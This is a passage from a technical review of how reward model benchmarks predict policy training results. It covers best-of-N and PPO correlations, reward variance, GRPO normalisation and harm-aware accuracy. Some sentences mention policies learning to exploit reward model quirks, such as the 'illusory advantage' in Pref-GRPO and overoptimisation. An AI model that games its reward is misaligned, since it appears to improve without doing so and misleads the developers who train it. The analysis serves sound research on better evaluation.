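A reward model used for training therefore needs to judge responses to the same prompt accurately, preferably responses from a single model. Some random errors also cancel out in training, because each update averages over many prompts, but a consistent preference for the wrong kind of response does not. In its post about PPE, LMArena likewise suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models. A leaderboard that reports only how well judges rank systems is therefore a poor guide for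 training a policy.

PPE's votes don't isolate either ability, because each vote compares responses from two different language models and a reward model can gain some accuracy by recognising the stronger one. The verified pairs avoid this problem because both responses in a pair come from the same model. They nevertheless correlated less strongly with the Arena scores, at 0.60 against 0.71 for the votes, but a difference that small is weak evidence with only nine reward models.

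### 113 reward models in best-of-16

Best-of-N experiments can include far more reward models, because every reward model can choose from the same set of responses. Malik and colleagues took 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The prompts came from seven tests of maths, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat.

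The correlation between average RewardBench 2 score and average downstream score was 0.87. For 113 independent reward models, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The uncertainty is greater than that because the 113 include variants that Malik and colleagues trained from a handful of base models and two preference datasets. If the 113 are only as informative as 20 independent reward models, the interval widens to 0.70 to 0.95. This is still much stronger evidence than the PPE experiment provides, but it applies only to best-of-N.

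Of the six domains in RewardBench 2, Factuality had the highest correlation with downstream results. Malik and colleagues point out that spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task. Maths scores predicted results on the two maths tests and on programming particularly well. Focus and Ties correlated less with all seven tests, which is not surprising, since none of them measures those skills directly. Two downstream tests, IFEval for instruction following and PopQA for factual knowledge, were harder to predict than the rest. They also correlated less with the other downstream tests, so the benchmark may not be the reason.

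Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. They had also tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that it hardly mattered which one was selected. If a policy answers 95% of questions correctly, even a perfect reward model can add at most 5 points, and small differences between reward models are hard to distinguish from noise. With the stronger policies, results no longer correlated across the downstream tests. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room for improvement, and a developer with a stronger policy should expect a weaker one.

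### Bad reward models make a benchmark look good

The correlation between benchmark scores and downstream performance depends on how much the reward models differ in quality as well as on how good the benchmark is. Suppose that downstream performance rises linearly with the benchmark score, with the same scatter everywhere. If the correlation is 0.5 in a group of similar reward models, it will be 0.87 in a group with three times the spread of benchmark scores, even though the benchmark is equally accurate at predicting any one reward model's result in both groups.

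The three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences are a clear example. They belong to a group of 17 that the researchers also used for PPO training. Malik and colleagues published all 17 models' scores on five benchmarks, along with their best-of-16 results. Those scores give the following Pearson correlations with the best-of-16 results:

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on reversed preferences |
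|---|---|---|
| PPE, votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Across all 17 reward models, every benchmark appears to predict policy performance very well. However, three of the models were trained to prefer bad answers, and any test that can recognise such models would do well on this set. Without those three, the correlation for the original RewardBench falls by more than half. The effect is even larger for PPO. Among the twelve reward models that match the policy's family and training prompts, including the three raises the correlation with RewardBench 2 from −0.26 to 0.88.

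The second column is more relevant to a developer, who would never consider the three bad models, but 14 reward models are still too few to settle which benchmark is best. The interval for RewardBench 2 runs from 0.18 to 0.88, and the one for PPE's votes from 0.66 to 0.96. The checkable part of PPE also shares two sources of questions with the downstream tests. Still, these data show no sign that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results better than the older benchmarks, apart from the original RewardBench.

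Bad reward models are still useful as a control, because a benchmark that failed to rank them last would be seriously flawed. Researchers should report the correlation with and without them.

### A simulated ground truth and flipped labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* used reward models as the ground truth to avoid the cost of human judges. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-N and for PPO without a KL penalty, starting from the same Llama model.

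Their measure of failure is policy regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average ground truth reward of the policy that a candidate produced. Let $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Then

$$\text{policy regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

A regret of 0 means that training with the candidate lost no performance, and 1 is the worst possible outcome. Policy regret compares the policy with the best possible policy, whereas selection regret compares it with the best policy that the available candidates could produce.

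Nobody can find the best possible policy, so the researchers trained one directly on the ground truth reward, $\pi^*$, and calculated how much of its improvement over the starting policy $\pi_0$ the candidate's policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If the starting policy averages 2 points, the policy trained on the ground truth averages 6, and the candidate's policy averages 5, the result is 3/4. Higher values mean lower regret.

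Accuracy on RewardBench's items had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The researchers also ranked the most accurate candidate's policy among the nine and averaged the reciprocal of its rank. This average would be 1 if the best policy were always picked and about 0.31 if the pick were random. Accuracy scored 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing but would often have missed the best candidate.

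These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Flipped labels make reward models worse in much the same way, whereas real reward models also differ in their base models, data and biases. If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would determine its usefulness completely. Suppose that its score is the ground truth plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings $d$ points of ground truth reward on average, where $d$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the ground truth. For randomly drawn pairs of responses,

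$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a $d$ of 0.10, 75% to 0.50, and 90% to 0.90. In the experiment, several reward models deviated from this curve even though random label flips were the only deliberate difference between them. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent comparisons.

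### Which responses made accuracy more predictive

The same experiment tested whether benchmark responses should come from the policy that developers plan to train. The researchers rebuilt the test set several times with responses from a single model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and downstream results:

| Source of the responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the starting policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
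| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO but the lowest for best-of-N. Most of the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated samples, so the source of the responses seems to matter little.

The quality of the responses being compared mattered more. The researchers sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them by ground truth reward, and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen responses came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, the best test sets paired top responses with middling ones. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, which means the reward model is used more often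 to compare good responses.

This result is relevant to benchmarks built from training checkpoints but doesn't test them, because all the Llama responses came from the starting policy. If response quality is what matters, later checkpoints may help mainly by supplying more good responses. A benchmark builder could get some of the same benefit with less compute by sampling many responses from the starting policy and keeping the best. But this would not reproduce the unusual responses that a policy learns during training and that exploit the reward model.

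The Spearman correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the researchers rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, even when the rewriting kept the meaning. Best-of-N was less sensitive to such paraphrasing. Accuracy on maths items correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

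Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the researchers instead fixed the number of simulated human comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N but made no clear difference for PPO.

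### A test with personal preferences

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) questions the assumption behind general benchmarks that one ranking of reward models is useful to everyone, because a reward model may reflect the rules of a particular application or organisation, such as which requests to refuse. A single score cannot fairly rank reward models built for different goals.

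A benchmark of personal preferences takes this idea further. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, paired responses of similar general quality, one of which addressed what a particular user wanted while the other deliberately ignored it. They used six reward models to select among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, and to train it with PPO. A larger Qwen model then graded the results against each user's criteria. The table averages their results over three subject areas:

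| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark's top scorer, InternLM2-7B, produced the best policy, so the selection regret is zero. But the reward model in last place, which scored barely above chance on the benchmark, produced the second-best policy, close behind at 0.329. Without InternLM2-7B, a developer relying on the benchmark would have picked Skywork-V2-8B, whose policy scored 0.142 after PPO, compared with 0.136 for the untrained policy.

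The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personal preferences did worse, with 0.09 each for best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. Ma and colleagues greatly overstate their results when they conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Six reward models in random order would match the best-of-16 ranking at least this well about a third of the time, and the PPO ranking about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals, but these describe each reward model's accuracy over the benchmark items and don't show what would happen with six other reward models.

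The comparison with the older sets is also uneven. The downstream test used the new benchmark's own questions and user criteria, so the new benchmark had an advantage like the one PPE gained from sharing its voters. To remove it, Ma and colleagues could have tested the policies on questions from different users. (The grader itself seems sound. It agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs.)

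### Differences between training runs

Some of the PPO results on personal preferences look unstable. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.043 on arts and 0.022 on society, both far below the untrained policy. The reward model may be that uneven, or the training may have gone wrong in a way that another run would not repeat. Readers cannot tell which from one result per reward model.

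Training involves chance, since the order of the prompts and the sampled responses depend on a random seed. Suppose that the standard deviation between runs with the same reward model is as large as the standard deviation between reward models' true results. With one run each, even a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+1}} \approx 0.71.$$

With four runs per reward model, the limit rises to 0.89. A low correlation can therefore mean that the benchmark is poor or that the training is noisy. Chance can also raise the correlation, especially when there are few reward models.

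The PPE experiment measured the noise from voting well. Each Arena score had an error of about 5 points, and the standard deviation between policies was 17 points, so this noise would limit a perfect benchmark to a correlation of about 0.96 with the scores. But Frick and colleagues report only one policy per reward model, so the error doesn't include variation between training runs. It is therefore unknown whether a second DPO run with InternLM2-7B-Reward would again score 1204.

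Repeating every run would take a lot of compute, and researchers with a fixed budget also need as many different reward models as possible. A sensible compromise is to train most reward models once and repeat a few several times. The repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, which researchers can use to estimate how high the correlation could have been.

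## Why equal accuracy can train unequal policies

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, two reward models had almost the same ranking accuracy on the same 500 training prompts (82.8% for internlm2-1_8b-reward and 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B). Across three training runs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with each, training with the Skywork model raised the ground truth reward by an average of 0.39 points, while training with the InternLM model lowered it by an average of 1.95. Accuracy measures how many items a reward model gets right, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are and on which items the model gets wrong.

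### How widely the scores spread

Razin and colleagues studied the spread. They define the reward variance of a reward model $r$, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a prompt $x$, as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt and their mean score. A reward model that gives these responses nearly the same score has low variance, even if it ranks them perfectly.

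Low variance slows training because each update is proportional to the advantage, the score minus the average. If every response scores close to the average, the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't quickly pick up speed either, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

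$$t_\gamma \ge c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the initial policy and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for the ground truth reward as well as for the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum training time ten times as long.

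The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts rewards to raise their variance under the initial policy and cites this theorem as the reason GRPO training should then be faster, but the theorem shows only that higher variance removes one obstacle to fast training.

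A reward model's accuracy does not determine the variance of its scores. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response (a number that sets the response's probability relative to the others). For any initial policy of this kind, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores all fall within a tiny range.

A reward model that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly can still train the policy quickly. One such model gives a very good response the highest score and scores all the others far lower, within a narrow range and in reverse order of quality. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Yet the training time is at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of the good response. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels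 of accuracy, so a developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which of two reward models will train the policy faster.

None of this applies to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. A best-of-N experiment therefore can't detect low variance, which is one reason a benchmark could predict best-of-N results well and training results poorly.

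### The better reward model depends on the initial policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two very good responses, $y$ and $y'$. Reward model $r$ gives 1 to $y$ and −1 to everything else, and $r'$ does the same with $y'$. If a policy writes $y$ with probability $p$, the variance of $r$ is $4p(1-p)$. That is 0.75 for a policy that writes $y$ a quarter of the time, but only 0.0004 for one that writes it once in 10,000 attempts.

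Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two sets of initial policies, $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, all with the same average ground truth reward. Policies in $\Pi$ write $y$ with probability at least $c$ and $y'$ with probability at most $1/T^2$. In $\Pi'$ the two responses change places. The training times are then:

| Initial policy | Training with $r$ | Training with $r'$ |
|---|---|---|
| In $\Pi$ | at most a constant | at least proportional to $T$ |
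| In $\Pi'$ | at least proportional to $T$ | at most a constant |

Since $T$ can be arbitrarily large, no single ranking of $r$ and $r'$ is right for both sets. These reward models are extreme, so the theorem shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

### Reward models with different spreads

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the initial policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt but shrank the differences between their scores.

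| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to a variance of 1 across all prompts and responses. The first column is therefore roughly the share of variance between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes in training.

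They then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, three times per reward model. The flattened ArmoRM was perfectly accurate, but it raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the ground truth reward under learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

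Among these six reward models, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in ground truth reward after one epoch. But the five trained reward models come in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so only the artificial one separates the two explanations. The correlation was also much weaker in three variations of the experiment:

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
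|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The last column averages variance with accuracy on both sources of responses. It had the highest correlation in all four experiments. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction. It was still a poor predictor in the third experiment, where the reward models had similar variances.

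### Dividing by the standard deviation

A small example shows how much the variance argument depends on the training algorithm. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt, with one logit for each. Reward model A ranks the responses perfectly, and reward model B puts one pair in the wrong order.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
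| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

A policy gradient step moves each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage under the reward model. Moving a logit changes the average true reward in proportion to the probability times the true advantage. The true reward therefore starts to improve at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \, A_{\text{true}}(y)\, A_r(y).$$

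The average true reward is 0.25, A's average score is 0.505 and B's is 0.16. Subtracting these averages gives

$$\text{A: } 0.36(-0.25)(-0.005) + 0.09(0.25)(0.005) + 0.01(0.75)(0.015) = 0.000675,$$

$$\text{B: } 0.36(-0.25)(-0.06) + 0.09(0.25)(-0.16) + 0.01(0.75)(0.84) = 0.0081.$$

B improves the policy 12 times as fast as A, despite its error, because its scores are further apart.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. The standard deviation is 0.0067 for A and 0.284 for B, so the rates become about 0.10 and 0.029, which makes A more than three times as fast as B. A's scores are the true rewards multiplied by 0.02, plus 0.5, so after the division A is equivalent to the ground truth.

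*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that without this division, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant. Switching from RLOO to GRPO could therefore reverse which of two reward models trains the better policy. The flattened ArmoRM would also train a much better policy with GRPO, because the per-prompt division would undo nearly all the flattening. Razin and colleagues trained with it only under RLOO.

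Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem when variance is low because the policy rarely writes the good response. In the example with $y$ and $y'$, a policy that writes $y$ a quarter of the time initially raises the logit of $y$ about 1,900 times as fast as one that writes it once in 10,000 attempts. The division only reduces this ratio to about 43. In practice the problem is worse, because fewer than 0.1% of the second policy's groups of eight responses would contain $y$. In the other groups all the scores are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them.

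This distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about whether variance matters under GRPO. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee more progress, after a rescaling of constants. That is reasonable for right-or-wrong rewards, where variance depends on how often the policy succeeds. But for learned scores, the rescaling includes the standard deviation itself, which differs between reward models.

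Dividing by the standard deviation can also be justified as a way of choosing the step size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses a prompt's reward variance to estimate how sharply the gradient changes there. The division then produces larger steps on prompts where the gradient changes less sharply, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, this converges faster than training without the division.

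### Noise in the scores

Scores from real reward models also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes the score of response $i$ as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is its true usefulness and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If the true differences within a group are small, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise along with them. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards it made little difference.

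Suppose A's and B's scores both contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. B's scores are so far apart that its rate after division only drops from 0.029 to 0.028. A's drops from 0.10 to 0.022, so B is again the better teacher. More generally, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, the error in a prompt's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to reward variance, all else being equal.

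Training runs show similar effects. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that when nearly all the rewards were the same, leaving out the division prevented abnormally large updates and made training more stable. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an "illusory advantage" in which a reward model gives similar images almost identical scores, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences, and the policy learns to exploit them.

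Multiplying all scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

This kind of noise lowers accuracy only when the test responses are close in quality. With the noise above, A would rank responses 1 and 2 correctly only 59% of the time. In a benchmark with responses from many different models, the differences in quality are larger, so A might still rank the responses correctly. Testing on the policy's own responses is therefore more likely to expose a reward model whose scores are too close together.

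### Equal accuracy on the policy's own responses

Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train six initial policies with RLOO. The table gives the increase in ground truth reward, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

| Initial policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
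| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 |

Three different reward models each produced the largest gain in ground truth reward for at least one policy, as the theorem allows, though some of their leads were within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and never produced the largest gain.

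The results for Pythia-1B don't fit the variance argument. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B both ranked 70.0% of that policy's response pairs correctly. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance, 0.528 against 0.405, yet it trained the worse policy. The gap was larger with GRPO, where the gains were 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B and 0.067 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

These runs used two responses per prompt. When the two scores differ, dividing by their standard deviation always produces the same pair of advantages, one positive and one negative. Apart from the KL penalty, the size of the score gap has no effect. The two reward models must therefore have differed in which pairs they got wrong, or in how their accuracy changed as training changed the policy.

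### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* takes up the question of which errors matter. It analyses policies that assign each response a logit, and asks which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest case, where changing one response's logit has no effect on the others', the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

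where $V$ is the policy's current average score. The researchers use this to sort errors by their effect on the ground truth reward.

- **Harmful:** a bad response gets the highest score, so the policy learns to write it. A bad response that gets only a middling score can also do harm if it is common, because the policy may spend a long time on it before finding something better.
- **Benign:** a response gets the wrong score, but the score is below $V$, so training pushes the policy away from it anyway. This is harmless unless the response was actually the best one. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are also benign.
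- **Beneficial:** a mediocre response gets a low score, which keeps the policy from settling for it.

The proof of the claim about rare responses requires these responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. So it doesn't rule out overoptimisation, in which a response that was rare at the start becomes common hundreds of steps later.

Beneficial errors are the most surprising category. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is then 0. The best response's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre one's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast. The probability of the best response falls at first, and the policy gets stuck on the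 mediocre one.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average drops to −0.9, the best response's logit rises at $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and the mediocre one's falls, so the policy moves directly to the best response.

According to the theorem behind this, the error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response $y_\star$ is rare enough. Training on the true reward takes at least a constant times $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, while training with the error takes at most a constant times $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$. Because the exponents are so close, the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only about threefold when the best response becomes a million times rarer. The actual ratio may be larger.

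Initial reward variance would wrongly predict which reward trains the policy faster here. The true reward is slower, yet its initial variance is 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the reward with the error. Its variance collapses later, once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre response, so a measurement before training would miss the collapse.

Mediocre responses are not always a trap. The theorem assumes that learning one response does not directly affect the others. If the mediocre and best responses are similar enough, learning the mediocre one also makes the best one more likely, so a low score for the mediocre one could slow training. If learning the mediocre response makes the best one less likely, the trap is worse.

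The paper also tests this idea with Qwen3-1.7B and instructions containing two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. The half-point reward correctly ranks a response that meets one constraint above a response that meets neither, but the policy trained on it learned only the easier constraint. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy could learn both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

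### Harm-aware accuracy

The researchers used these categories to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy passes an item if every worse response scores below either the better response or the policy's average score:

$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{y \in W_i} r(x_i,y) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^{+}),\, \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big].$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ is the better response, $W_i$ is the set of worse ones, and $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average score of ten responses that the initial policy generates for the same prompt.

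If a reward model scores an item's better response 0.2 and its only worse response 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts the item as wrong. If the policy's average score on that prompt is 0.6, harm-aware accuracy counts the item as right, because both responses score below the average and training would push the policy away from both. If the average is 0.3, harm-aware accuracy also counts the item as wrong, because the worse response scores above the average and training would reinforce it.

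Harm-aware accuracy can therefore never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and the gap between them depends on the policy. The gap was 5 to 11 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It was at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, because hardly any dataset responses scored below that policy's average.

A reward model could also get 100% on this measure by scoring every dataset response below the policy's average, whatever order it put them in. Developers should therefore check ordinary accuracy as well.

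### The test on four policies

The researchers trained four policies with 13 reward models each, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and three random seeds. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. They computed selection regret as a percentage:

$$100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest increase in ground truth reward with any of the 13, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the increase with the reward model that has the highest accuracy.

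Their published results for each reward model give the following Spearman correlations with the increase in ground truth reward. Selection regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (26%) | 0.29 (0%) | −0.24 (28%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 (18%) | 0.40 (0%) | −0.40 (24%) |
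| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.19 (22%) | −0.89 (25%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.18 (6%) |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies and made little or no difference to the correlation for the other two. No correlation was above 0.4, and three of the eight on training prompts were negative. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo, choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy was slightly worse than choosing at random, which would have an average regret of about 25% and 14%, respectively.

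Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was the worst predictor of performance for every policy, and for OLMo it ranked the reward models in nearly reverse order. A peculiarity of ArmoRM is unlikely to fully explain this, because when a GPT model compared the trained OLMo policies with the original, their win rates had a correlation of −0.88 with RewardBench 2 accuracy.

They also tried giving more weight to items whose responses the policy was more likely to write, since errors on unlikely responses should be harmless. This did not consistently help.

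All these figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 reward models, six of which belong to one series, Skywork-Reward-V2. A correlation of 0.40 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.8. The zero regret for both Llama policies depends on a single reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which had the highest harm-aware accuracy and trained the best policy in both cases.

The correlations depended heavily on the choice of ground truth. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B raised the correlation from −0.11 to 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. But five of the 13 candidates were from the same series as the new ground truth. They agreed with it more often than most of the others, and they trained the five policies it scored highest. Among the other eight candidates, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.67, respectively.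 Low correlations are therefore not inevitable, but a simulated ground truth related to some of the candidates can make accuracy look more predictive than it is.

Harm-aware accuracy also doesn't explain why the two reward models at the start of this section trained unequal policies. The InternLM model scored 85.0% and the Skywork model 85.2%. The GPT judge preferred the policy trained with the InternLM model to the untrained Llama in only 0.9% of comparisons, so training had made the policy worse. Yet the same reward model trained the best of the 13 OLMo policies. Harm-aware accuracy leaves out some harmless errors, but it doesn't give extra weight to the most harmful ones. It also can't include errors on responses that are missing from the test set, such as any that a policy discovers during training.

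### The cost of a score that depends on the policy

Measuring harm-aware accuracy takes far fewer responses than training. The researchers sampled 5,000 responses per policy, and every reward model could score the same ones. Training one policy with all 13 reward models and three seeds took about 3 million responses.

The greater drawback of reward variance and harm-aware accuracy is that they depend on the initial policy and the prompts as well as the reward model. A leaderboard such as RewardBench 2's gives each reward model one score that any developer can look up, but a leaderboard for these measures would need a separate column for every initial policy. A developer who fine-tunes their own starting policy would not find it on any public list.

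Benchmark builders could do part of this work by publishing each reward model's raw score for every response. A developer would then only have to sample from their own policy and score those samples with each candidate to get the averages needed for harm-aware accuracy. The same samples would also give the reward variance. But the developer would still be using the benchmark's prompts, and in these experiments switching to RewardBench 2's prompts and responses hurt prediction more than the harm-aware adjustment helped it on average.

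## Whether a ranking holds for another policy family

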